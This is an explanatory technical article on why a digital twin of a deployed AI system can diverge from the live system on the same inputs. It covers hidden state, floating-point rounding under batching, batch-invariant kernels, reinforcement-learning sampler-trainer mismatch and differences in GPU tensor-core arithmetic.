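# Why a digital twin of a deployed AI system can receive the same inputs and still behave differently

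## What is a digital twin of an AI system, and when does it match?

A digital twin is a working copy of a particular system that is already in service. Engineers feed it data from the real system and use it to study what that system did or to predict what it will do. Aircraft engines and factory machines have such twins. The owner of an AI system can make one by running the same model and code on a second set of computers and giving them the same data. The original, with its real users and hardware, is called the live system.

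A digital twin often behaves differently from its original. Suppose a shop runs an AI assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds. The assistant refuses a refund it should have granted. When the shop's engineers feed the recorded conversation to the twin, it grants the refund, even though nobody has changed the model and every recorded word arrived intact. To find out what differed, the engineers need to be clear about what a twin copies and what would count as the same behaviour.

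### From machines to software

Michael Grieves, a specialist in how manufacturers manage products from design to disposal, put the idea of a digital twin on a single slide in 2002. *Digital Twin* (Grieves and Vickers, 2017) describes the slide as showing a real space, a virtual space, data flowing from the real space to the virtual one, and information flowing back. Grieves first called this the Mirrored Spaces Model. According to *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems* (Grieves, 2019), the name "digital twin" came from John Vickers of NASA.

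Grieves and Vickers distinguish a prototype twin, which describes a design, from a twin instance, which stays linked to one manufactured object throughout its life and records its repairs, replaced parts and sensor readings. A digital twin of an AI system is a twin instance because it copies one deployment, including its settings and history. A model that anyone can download is closer to a prototype twin.

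In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine released a broader definition that covers natural and social systems as well as engineered ones. According to the Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of its original, keeps updating with data from it, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Information must flow both ways, so what people learn from the twin also changes how they run the original.

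A general simulator isn't tied to a particular real system. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, describe a simulator as a program that encodes the mechanism behind some phenomenon and runs it long enough to produce a trace of behaviour. A driving simulator can show how a type of car brakes on ice even if no car of that type has been built. A twin usually contains a simulator, but its operators can also take new measurements from the real system when the simulator's information is missing or out of date. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting a generic model of the world as a twin only when it is tied to a specific counterpart and someone keeps it up to date.

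A one-off copy has a specific counterpart, but nobody keeps it up to date. If an engineer copies the shop's assistant in March, the copy may be perfect at first. By June the shop has rewritten its refund policy and the assistant has stored notes on thousands of customers, and the copy has neither the new policy nor the notes. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) uses "copy" more loosely, to include systems that developers have retrained on other data or rebuilt with another learning algorithm, and grades them by how many of the original's outputs they preserve and how closely. People expect a twin that runs the same weights to repeat the original word for word, but they wouldn't expect that of a retrained model.

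Synchronisation keeps a twin connected to its system but cannot by itself make the twin's model valid, as contributor Guodong Shao points out in *The Present and Evolution of Twinning*, a panel by D'Ambrogio, Hua and colleagues (2025). The panel also notes that published definitions of a digital twin sometimes contradict each other. They tend to share the phrase "fit for purpose", which appears in both the international standard for manufacturing twins and the National Academies' account. On this view, fidelity is how closely the twin agrees with the live system on the behaviour that matters for a stated use. A twin built to forecast how often the shop's assistant refuses refunds could get the wording of every refusal wrong and still have high fidelity.

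### Facebook's copy of Facebook

Grieves and Vickers admit that a twin that performed exactly like a physical machine would need every law of physics built into it. A twin of software avoids that problem because it can run the original's code. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, described how Facebook, now Meta, did this with WW, a scaled-down simulation of its social network. Bots acting as users sent each other messages and friend requests, and sometimes tried to scam each other. They acted on the real platform, which had several hundred million lines of code, rather than on a model of it, as in a traditional simulation.

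The bots acted on Facebook's back end, the part of the software that users don't see. They called Facebook's internal code libraries directly, without clicking on screens or sending web requests. But a friend request from one bot to another still went through the same production code as a real one.

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguished two easily confused qualities. Platform realism is the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, and end user realism is the degree to which its simulated users behave like real ones. WW was built on the real platform, but how realistic its users needed to be depended on the task. Bots that kept sending each other messages were enough to catch certain faults in the Messenger app, because those faults reduced the number of messages sent. Work on scams required more realistic behavior, so Facebook trained scammer bots by reinforcement learning, a form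 of trial and error with rewards, and wrote rules for how their targets would respond.

By contrast, *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) presents a twin that models the platform as well as its users. It has four linked components, which represent users, videos, interactions and the platform, and 48 types of action that operate on them. Such a twin allows experiments with a recommendation policy, but unlike WW, it would never reproduce a bug in a real platform's code.

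Even WW differed from Facebook by design. A bot must not message a real person, and the bots' activity must not affect the figures the company uses to monitor its real service. Ahlgren and colleagues explain that the platform therefore needs a limited ability to distinguish bot accounts, which Facebook provided through switches that already existed in its production systems. The same program could then handle a bot's action and a real user's action differently at certain points. The team describes the intervention as minimal, but some difference was unavoidable, because a copy that treated bots exactly like people would have exposed people to the bots. Similarly, the shop's twin must not pay out real money, so at least the step that issues the refund has to differ.

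WW also had no control over the platform it ran on. More than 100,000 code changes a week were landing in Facebook's repository, and the social graph, the record of who is connected to whom, kept changing too. The same simulation script could run on a different version of the platform a few days later.

Ahlgren, Bojarczuk and colleagues named this kind of system a cyber-cyber digital twin in *Facebook's Cyber-Cyber and Cyber-Physical Digital Twins* (2021). A cyber-cyber twin is software that simulates other software, and it both draws on the original's behaviour and influences it. *EvoCLINICAL* (2023) applies the idea to a cancer registry's software.

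### How a language model produces an answer

Many of the AI systems that people now want to twin contain a language model, so a few terms from that field come first. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has fixed. From the tokens so far (the shop's instructions, the customer's messages, the reply up to that point) the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The standard conversion gives token i, with score z_i, the probability

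p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature.

Sampling means picking the next token at random according to these probabilities. If the next token is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4 at temperature 1, those probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "yes" approaches 1. This is why "temperature 0" usually means greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token.

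Greedy decoding removes random sampling, which should help a twin repeat its original, but most live systems don't use it. The experiments in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used temperature 1.0 because it is the default at most providers and the aim was to measure agents as companies deploy them. Some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026).

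A server is a computer that receives requests over a network and sends back results, usually for many users at once. A log is the record a system keeps, as it runs, of what came in, what went out, and when. Replay means feeding logged inputs to a system again.

### Six things that decide behaviour

What the live system does at a given moment depends on six things:

- its weights and code
- the recorded input, such as the customer's message as the log holds it
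- hidden state, meaning anything else that affects the output but is absent from the input the twin receives (saved notes about the customer, for instance, or the contents of a database that the assistant consults)
- the computing set-up: the chips, the software that drives them, and how many requests the server computes together
- timing, including the order in which messages arrive and how long each step takes
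- random draws, whether in choosing tokens or anywhere else in the software

The live system's output is y = f(w, x, h, c, t, r), where w is the weights and code, x the input, h the hidden state, c the computing set-up, t the timing and r the random draws. A twin that copies only w and the recorded input x has its own values for the other four, so it computes f(w, x, h′, c′, t′, r′). Its output is guaranteed to equal y only if those four values are the same in both systems, or if their differences don't affect the output for that input.

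The "no effect" clause often applies in practice. When a customer returns an unopened item the next day with a receipt, the assistant will approve the return with almost any random draw and on almost any chip. But a small difference can change its answer to a borderline request. So a twin may agree with its original on ten thousand easy requests and differ on the hard one that the engineers are investigating.

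The six headings also overlap. For example, heavy traffic changes the timing of requests, and it also changes the computing set-up because the server processes more requests together.

Exact replay is possible when an operator can make every condition the same. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a model replayed exactly when it ran locally and handled a single stream of requests with a fixed seed (the number that determines a random number generator's sequence of draws), while hosted models vary even at temperature 0. These local conditions are hard to meet in a live service with thousands of simultaneous users.

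Later work with WW shows how much hidden state can matter when the code is the same. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of test account in Meta's Facebook, Messenger and Instagram apps. Some accounts were empty, like those of people who had just joined, while others had accumulated posts, messages and connections in a WW simulation. With the populated accounts, automated tests exercised 38 per cent more of the code on average and found 115 per cent more faults. These figures measure how well tests find bugs, not how far a twin's behaviour differs from the original's, but they do mean that a copy of the apps with empty accounts would have left a large share of their behaviour unobserved. Testing also used up the accounts' state. Once automated tests had opened all the new messages, no notifications were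 left to read, so Meta had to limit how often it reused an account.

Random draws do not have to come from a language model. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) starts from 147 archived runs of an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. The study reruns the agent's code from all 71 failed runs, unchanged, in a fresh copy of AppWorld. No model takes part, so any mismatch must have another source. One version of the replay uses the declared settings, including the seed 123. Another resets the random number generator to 123 before every recorded step. The comparison is needed because a seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers, and a program that has made one extra draw is at a different place in that sequence. The archive did not establish how the original software handled its generator, and the study treats the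 resets as a controlled change without claiming that they reproduce what the original did.

### Same words, same odds or same result

When engineers say that a twin matches, they may mean any of three things.

The strictest kind of match is identical output, where the twin produces the same tokens in the same order. Incident reconstruction calls for this. To learn how the assistant came to refuse one customer on Tuesday, the shop needs that exact refusal and the steps that led to it, so a twin that usually refuses such customers isn't enough. Engineers can often get an exact reconstruction without running the model at all. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint of the entire request. During replay, a request with the same fingerprint gets the stored response. But a changed instruction produces a new fingerprint, for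 which the log holds no response. Finding out what the assistant would have done under different instructions therefore requires calling the model again, and an exact match is no longer assured. For this reason, *Causal Agent Replay* reports the rate at which replayed actions match the recorded ones.

A weaker requirement is that the twin have the same distribution of outputs, so that over many runs it gives each kind of response as often as the live system does. Suppose both refuse a certain borderline request 30 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Their distributions are identical, but on any pair of runs they make the same decision with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Someone comparing transcripts in pairs would find different decisions in 42 per cent of them and might reject a twin whose refusal rate is exactly right. Two runs of the live system would differ just as often,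 and this rate is called the noise floor. A match in distribution is enough for forecasting rates. The shop wants to know how many of next month's requests the assistant will refuse, so the two copies don't need to refuse on the same runs. OpenAI's deployment simulation has a similar aim. It regenerates replies to recorded conversations to estimate how a new model will behave after release.

The last way a twin can match is by producing the same outcomes over a whole interaction, such as whether the customer got the money and which records changed, even if its wording and steps differ. The AppWorld study treats this separately from identical output. Its main procedure stops at the first output that differs from the record, while a separate procedure continues through the remaining code and compares the end result with the changes the archived agent made to the database.

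Testing a change usually requires a match in outcomes rather than identical output, because a repair to the assistant's code is supposed to alter what happens along the way. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, record an agent's run at every point where something unpredictable enters, such as a model's response or a tool's result. To test new code, they replay some of those points from the record and run the others live. For each of six recorded failures, the resulting tests failed on the faulty code and passed on repaired code and on harmless changes. The benchmark's model calls were simulated, so it is good evidence that the method can tell a repair from a fault, but much weaker evidence about how a real model would react once a repair had changed its prompt. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of tool responses is no longer enough once the agent makes a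 request that is not on the list.

Matching at one of these levels only partly carries over to the others. If the twin's output and the world's replies are identical at every step, the outcomes are the same too. Matching the distribution of single replies doesn't guarantee the same outcomes, because the twin's customers or databases may respond differently from the real ones and lead the conversation into situations that are not in the recording. Runs with the same outcome can also differ in behavior, as when two runs both end in a refund but the system insulted the customer first in one of them.

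The level of match has to be chosen before recording starts because, as *Replayable Financial Agents* observes, it determines which fields the recorder must preserve. A shop that has saved only the text of its conversations can compare wording later, but it cannot check whether the twin's refund would have left the accounts in the same state.

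## Why does the same model answer the same prompt differently?

Greedy decoding removes chance from the choice of tokens. Even so, the live assistant and the twin often give different answers when the shop's engineers load the same weights on both, set both to temperature 0 and send both the same prompt. The usual reason is how many other people were using the server at that moment, which is unrelated to the customer whose conversation the engineers are replaying.

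### Rounding makes the order of additions matter

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent, much like scientific notation. The AI company Thinking Machines published what became the standard account of the problem in September 2025. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts from two lines of Python:

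(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Python keeps about 16 significant digits, so the numbers it can store near 1e20 are 16,384 apart. When it adds 0.1 to 1e20, it rounds the sum back down to 1e20, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept.

Unlike in ordinary arithmetic, moving the brackets can change a floating-point sum, even when the numbers are less extreme than these. Thinking Machines added four numbers between 0.0000000001 and 1 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero. Language models usually run in formats with far fewer significant digits than Python's (a common one, bfloat16, keeps two or three), and they perform billions of additions for every token.

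### How other people's requests change the order

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with a hundred or more cores that work at the same time. To keep the cores busy, a server processes many users' requests together as a batch. The batch size changes constantly because new requests join and finished ones leave between tokens.

The arithmetic happens in kernels, small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on the chip. A fast kernel divides up its work according to how much there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that uses two processors to add up rows of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If there is only one row, the processors split it so that neither sits idle. One computes a + b while the other computes c + d, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows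 and adds each one from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

Suppose the arithmetic keeps three significant digits, and a row contains a = 100 and b, c and d = 0.4 each. If the row is added from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100 at every step, so the total is 100. If the row is split in two and added as (a + b) + (c + d), the last step is 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. The row's total changes because the presence or absence of three other rows changes the order in which its numbers are added.

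Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, found the same dependence in the code of a released kernel for attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The code uses the batch size to calculate how many pieces to split each conversation into. For a very long conversation, its formula gives 64 pieces when the request runs alone and 9 when it runs with seven others of similar length.

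A language model's forward pass, the computation that turns the tokens so far into scores for the next one, normally contains no atomic adds, though many engineers have blamed them for the varying answers. In an atomic add, each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes. The order of additions then depends on which core finishes first, so identical inputs can give different results. A forward pass can usually avoid this because there are enough rows for each core to process whole ones, and a kernel that does split a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

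The measurements support this. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each test sequence alone twice before running it in a batch, and the two solo runs always produced the same top token. Races between cores are still possible, however. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe a classic method that splits a matrix multiplication and combines the parts with atomic adds. An operator who uses such a kernel would have both problems.

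Batch size, by contrast, readily changes results. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a large matrix, then multiplied the same row as part of a batch of 2,048. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference came from rounding, and it was this large because each sum contained thousands of products as large as a million. Rerunning the script on the same machine gives the same difference.

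The server as a whole is deterministic, in that the same requests in the same batches would produce the same outputs. Neither a single customer nor engineers who have only that customer's log can recreate those batches. The twin has the same weights and input as the live system, but it doesn't process them in the same batches. To repeat the live system's arithmetic, the engineers would need to know the batch size at every token of the reply. Switching to another type of processor wouldn't help, since CPU servers batch requests too.

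### From the last digit to a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. If the best candidate for the next token scores 14.2 and the runner-up scores 9.6, a shift of 0.1 doesn't change their order, but it can if the scores are 14.20 and 14.15. The model then emits a different token, which is called a flip. Each later token depends on the tokens before it, so after a flip the two runs are continuing different texts.

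Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

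Both continuations are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. The 992 runs that agreed on Queens must have diverged again many times, since no more than 78 of them produced the same text. With the shop's assistant, a different word in an early sentence might lead it to look up a different clause of the returns policy, and a different word at the point where it grants or denies the refund would change the decision directly.

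In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then under realistic traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once two answers differed, almost none of their remaining tokens matched.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the model's KV cache, the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, between a batched run and a reference run. The discrepancy stayed small and did not build up before the first flip, where it jumped about fortyfold in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Engineers who compare a twin's transcript with the original should therefore start at the first token that differs, because the later differences are mostly a consequence of it.

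### How often does an answer diverge?

Let p be the chance that any one token flips, and treat each token as independent of the others. An answer of n tokens then escapes every flip with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each token independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of differing between runs, the chance that a 1,000-token answer differs somewhere is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

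The flip rate in the example is fairly low. Chu and colleagues measured flips in five small open-weight models on mathematics and programming problems, counting only positions where the preceding text was identical in both runs. The rate ranged from about 0.3 to 1.3 per cent across combinations of model and benchmark. The table applies the same formula to both ends of that range.

| Chance of a flip per token | 100-token answer diverges | 1,000-token answer diverges |
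|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.3% | 73% | over 99.9% |

Treating the risk at each token as independent is a simplification, though, and it failed badly in the Feynman experiment. If every token had carried a 0.1 per cent risk, about 97 of the 1,000 runs would have diverged within the first 102 tokens, but none did. The risk is concentrated where two tokens nearly tie, and all runs of one prompt reach the first near-tie at the same point in the text.

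Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured this concentration in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across 32,640 steps, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 caused 62 flips. All 62 occurred where the gap between the top two scores was below 0.05, and only 4.3 per cent of steps had gaps that narrow. Chu and colleagues found that in four of their five models, the token that replaced the original was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, which was trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about a tenth of the replacements came from outside the top 50.

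Clustering of near-ties in some answers changes the forecast even when the average risk per token is right. Suppose half of all answers contain no near-ties and the other half carry a 0.2 per cent risk of diverging at each token. The average risk is still 0.1 per cent, but only about 43 per cent of 1,000-token answers would diverge.

The kernel adds numbers in a fixed order for a given batch shape, and there may be only a few orders in all, so the rounding differences aren't independent draws either. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics with batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the software used the same order for all three.

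The paper also reports batch shapes at which the problem vanished. With sequences of 512 tokens, one model gave the same gaps between top scores at every batch size tested. With 384 tokens, it gave the same gaps in a batch of 32, but more than half of them changed in batches of 8 or 16. An engineer who tested a twin only at 512 tokens would see perfect agreement and might wrongly conclude that the shop's conversations were unaffected at any length.

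### Making the result independent of the batch

Batch invariance means that a request's result doesn't depend on how many other requests the server computes with it. Thinking Machines achieved it by rewriting the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all add numbers up, so that each sum always runs in the same order. Operations that treat every number separately didn't need to change.

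Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a model at a manageable size. It divides each number in a row by the row's root mean square, which requires summing the squares of the whole row. The batch-invariant kernel always gives each row to a single core. In a small batch, this leaves some cores idle, whereas an ordinary kernel would split the rows among them. But a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

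In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of many products. An ordinary library has many versions of the multiplication kernel and chooses one based on the size of the matrices. Some split each sum between cores, and some use chip instructions that add in a different order. The fix was to compile one version and use it for every size, which made these multiplications about 20 per cent slower than Nvidia's own library.

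Attention was harder to make consistent because its sums run over the whole conversation, part of which may already be in the KV cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. It needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones, or five in total. If it processed all 128 tokens at once, it would need only four, and the additions would be grouped differently. Thinking Machines solved this by writing the new entries into the cache before attention begins, so that the layout is always the same.

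A long conversation also has to be split between cores, or most of the chip would sit idle. Ordinary kernels split it evenly into a varying number of pieces, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size, so at 256 tokens per piece, 1,000 tokens always become three full pieces and one of 232.

With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical, but generation was slower. On one GPU with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

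The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes of this kind. vLLM's mode needs a fairly recent Nvidia GPU, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. Cooper and colleagues note that batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. New kernels can also bring the problem back. Bao and colleagues examined kernels written by AI agents and found that, of the 83 to which batch invariance applied, 19 were not batch-invariant. The usual tests miss this because they accept any answer close enough to a reference.

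Besides varying the batch size, a busy server may read a long prompt in one go or in chunks, and it may reuse cached results from an earlier request that began with the same words. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names this reuse and batching as reasons SGLang's output varied at temperature 0. In *Vosti* (2026), Qin, Du and colleagues tested the deterministic modes against all of these variations. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode reproduced the scores exactly in all 784 comparisons. With Google's Gemma3-4B and the same attention software, it matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batches and in none of the 90 that varied the chunks.

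Their test is much stricter than comparing text, since a single changed bit in any score counts as a mismatch, and many such mismatches would never change a token. But the results mean that a deterministic mode that works for one model may not work for another. Qin and colleagues built a serving engine, Vosti, and used formal proofs to show that such variations cannot change its scores, assuming that the compiler and certain other components behave correctly. Vosti passed every comparison on seven models.

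None of this helps reproduce a conversation that the live system has already had on ordinary kernels. If the shop installs batch-invariant kernels only on the twin, the twin will give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the recorded refusal. Both systems need the same batch-invariant kernels before the conversation takes place.

### Checking the fast answer

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those nobody will replay. Gond and colleagues measured this in SGLang. Eleven ordinary requests running together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a reproducible answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

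With LLM-42, the server instead generates a short run of tokens with its usual fast kernels and checks them before releasing them to the user. To check them, it feeds them through the same model again in a block of fixed size. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever their input has the same shape, so this second pass gives the same result however busy the server is. If the tokens from the two passes match, the server releases them. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the second pass's token at that point and resumes from there. In both cases, it replaces the first pass's cache entries with those from the second, because differences left in the cache could affect later tokens.

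The check adds little overhead because the tokens already exist and the model can process them in parallel, which it can't do while generating them. In the mixed test, with one reproducible request among eleven, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. The amount of recomputation depends heavily on the dataset. When all 4,096 requests in a test had to be reproducible, a dataset based on scientific papers caused 3,351 rollbacks and made the server recompute 11 per cent of the tokens, while another with shorter prompts caused no rollbacks.

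Since flips happen at near-ties, Chu and colleagues check only the steps where the top two scores are close. On Llama-3.1-8B, they had to check 19 per cent of steps to make every test answer reproducible, which added 29 per cent to the running time. Checking every step, as LLM-42 does, added 65 per cent. On the model trained from DeepSeek-R1's output, near-ties were so common that they had to check half the steps, and their prototype was slower than full checking. They chose the threshold for "close" by trial on sample problems, so the method could still miss a flip at a wider gap.

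Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but hold the batch size constant by padding every generation step to 256 places with dummy tokens. They process prompts one at a time. In their tests, this approach produced 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant kernels, but it wastes most of the chip's capacity when few people are using the server.

### Training the model to have fewer near-ties

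All these methods accept the model's near-ties and control the arithmetic around them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead. They fine-tuned it, which means training an existing model a little further, with an extra penalty whenever the top two scores were too close:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two highest scores, m is the gap the training aims for and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the gap exceeds m. They measured how much batching changed the gap on the hardware, and set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the size of these changes.

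On school mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the number of flips by 35 per cent compared with the same fine-tuning without it. The share of answers that diverged between batch sizes of 1 and 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. Accuracy, which started at only 36 per cent, dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the size of the gap required. The benefit didn't carry over to programming problems.

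This kind of fine-tuning cannot guarantee a match. The penalty discourages narrow gaps but does not rule them out, and the remaining flips happened at gaps of the same typical size as before. The experiments used only very small models, so the effect on a large one is unknown. Fine-tuning also produces new weights, so the shop would have to deploy the fine-tuned model in both the live assistant and the twin, which would change the live assistant's answers.

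### When two copies of a model train together

Small numerical differences can also harm reinforcement learning for language models, which commonly uses two copies of the same model. The sampler generates answers on fast serving software. The trainer runs on different software, calculates how probable each token in those answers was, and adjusts the weights to favour answers that earned a reward. The method assumes that both copies assign the same probabilities. In practice their kernels differ, so the trainer learns from answers that came from a slightly different model.

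Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems in three separate runs. In the first run, which had no correction, the reward rose for a while and then collapsed. Around the same time, near step 318, the gap between the probabilities from the model's two copies, the sampler and the trainer, spiked. The second run multiplied each token's influence by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, so a token with probability 0.5 in the sampler and 0.4 in the trainer counted for 0.8. Training went smoothly. The third run used batch-invariant kernels and matched the two copies bit for bit, which kept the gap at zero. Training again went smoothly, without the correction.

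In the third run, removing the mismatch also removed the collapse, which is better evidence that the mismatch caused it than the timing of the spike. The timing alone wouldn't show which caused which, since a failing training run could also drive the copies apart. A larger follow-up, the 2026 paper *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, supports this. It compared ordinary sampling software with a sampler that exactly matched the trainer, and reports that the ordinary run's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the matched run's climbed to 0.753. The average difference per token between the ordinary sampler and the trainer was small, but a few tokens differed greatly. In one sampled sentence, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", where the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon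 and a new line.

Mixture-of-experts models can amplify small numerical differences. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, which it picks by score. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a tiny numerical difference can change which experts run, so the token goes through different weights. In their measurements, a model without experts showed only small discrepancies, while a mixture-of-experts model occasionally showed very large ones.

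Exact arithmetic may not be the only way to control the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, and that repeatedly halving the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, keeps it at a safe level. That fits the matched runs. Rounding causes the initial difference between the copies, and the course of training affects how large it becomes.

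## What do different chips, compilers and number formats change?

Batch-invariant kernels keep server load from changing an answer, but they can still give different results on different types of GPU. Suppose the live assistant runs on Nvidia's H100 chips and the shop's engineers rent older A100s for the twin. Both systems use the same weights and software, and each handles one request at a time at temperature 0. The twin may still grant the refund that the live assistant refused, because the two chips run different kernels and do arithmetic differently.

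Nvidia warns in its documentation that the same matrix function with the same inputs may not give bit-identical results on GPUs with different architectures, or chip designs. In *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user quotes the manual for cuBLAS, Nvidia's main matrix library. In it, Nvidia guarantees the same bits on every run if the GPUs have the same architecture and number of cores, but only within one version of the software. A routine update to either system could therefore make the twin's results differ from the original's.

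### Kernels chosen for the chip

When a fast kernel splits a long sum between cores, the best number of pieces depends on the chip. Cooper and colleagues applied a common rule for choosing that number to one multiplication from a language model. The rule gave 2 pieces per sum on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100, so each chip grouped the additions differently.

Other software uses an autotuner, which runs many candidate kernels on the local machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on all three chips for nine matrix sizes, and it chose the same kernel on every chip for only three of them. Most of the differing choices didn't affect the numbers, but for two of the nine sizes the outputs differed between chips. Repeating the search on the same A100 changed the chosen kernel for one size, because two candidates were almost equally fast. So even two identical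 servers can use different kernels if each runs its own search.

### Arithmetic inside the chip

GPUs do most of a language model's multiplication in tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Ordinary processor arithmetic follows IEEE 754, a standard that specifies the result of each addition and multiplication to the last bit. Tensor cores mostly don't follow it. They add several products and round once at the end, because rounding after every addition would take extra circuitry. Manufacturers seldom document the details.

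In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked out those details for eleven Nvidia GPUs. They fed each chip inputs for which different designs would give different answers, then wrote a software model that fitted the results. They compared the model's outputs with the chip's on millions of random inputs and corrected the model until the two matched. The table gives their findings for 16-bit inputs and 32-bit results, from the oldest chip to the newest.

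| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept while adding |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |

All these chips cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. A decimal example shows why group size matters. Suppose an adder must sum 100 and seven copies of 0.3, and it keeps one decimal place while summing a group but drops it from the group's total. If it adds four numbers first, starting with the 100, it gets 100.9, which it cuts to 100. Adding the other four gives 101.2, which it cuts to 101. An adder that takes all eight at once gets 102.1, which it cuts to 102. An adder that keeps no decimal places while summing would cut every 0.3 to zero and get 100.

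A sum can also depend on which factors were multiplied to get one of its terms, even when the product is the same. Khattak and Mikaitis had a V100 add two tiny numbers to 2.25. The result included the tiny numbers when the chip had computed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but not when it had computed it as 1 × 2.25, because the chip doesn't shift a product into standard form before adding it.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between generations and wrote a program that reproduces tensor-core arithmetic on a CPU. Its results matched the GPU's bit for bit in all 100,000 random block multiplications they tried, and the user only needs to know which GPU did the original work. The shop's engineers could therefore check an H100's multiplication without an H100. However, Badash and colleagues haven't yet built the program into a complete language model, and reproducing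 attention would take further reverse engineering.

The differences are even larger between manufacturers. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports that AMD's matrix cores evaluate these sums in significantly different ways from Nvidia's equivalent units.

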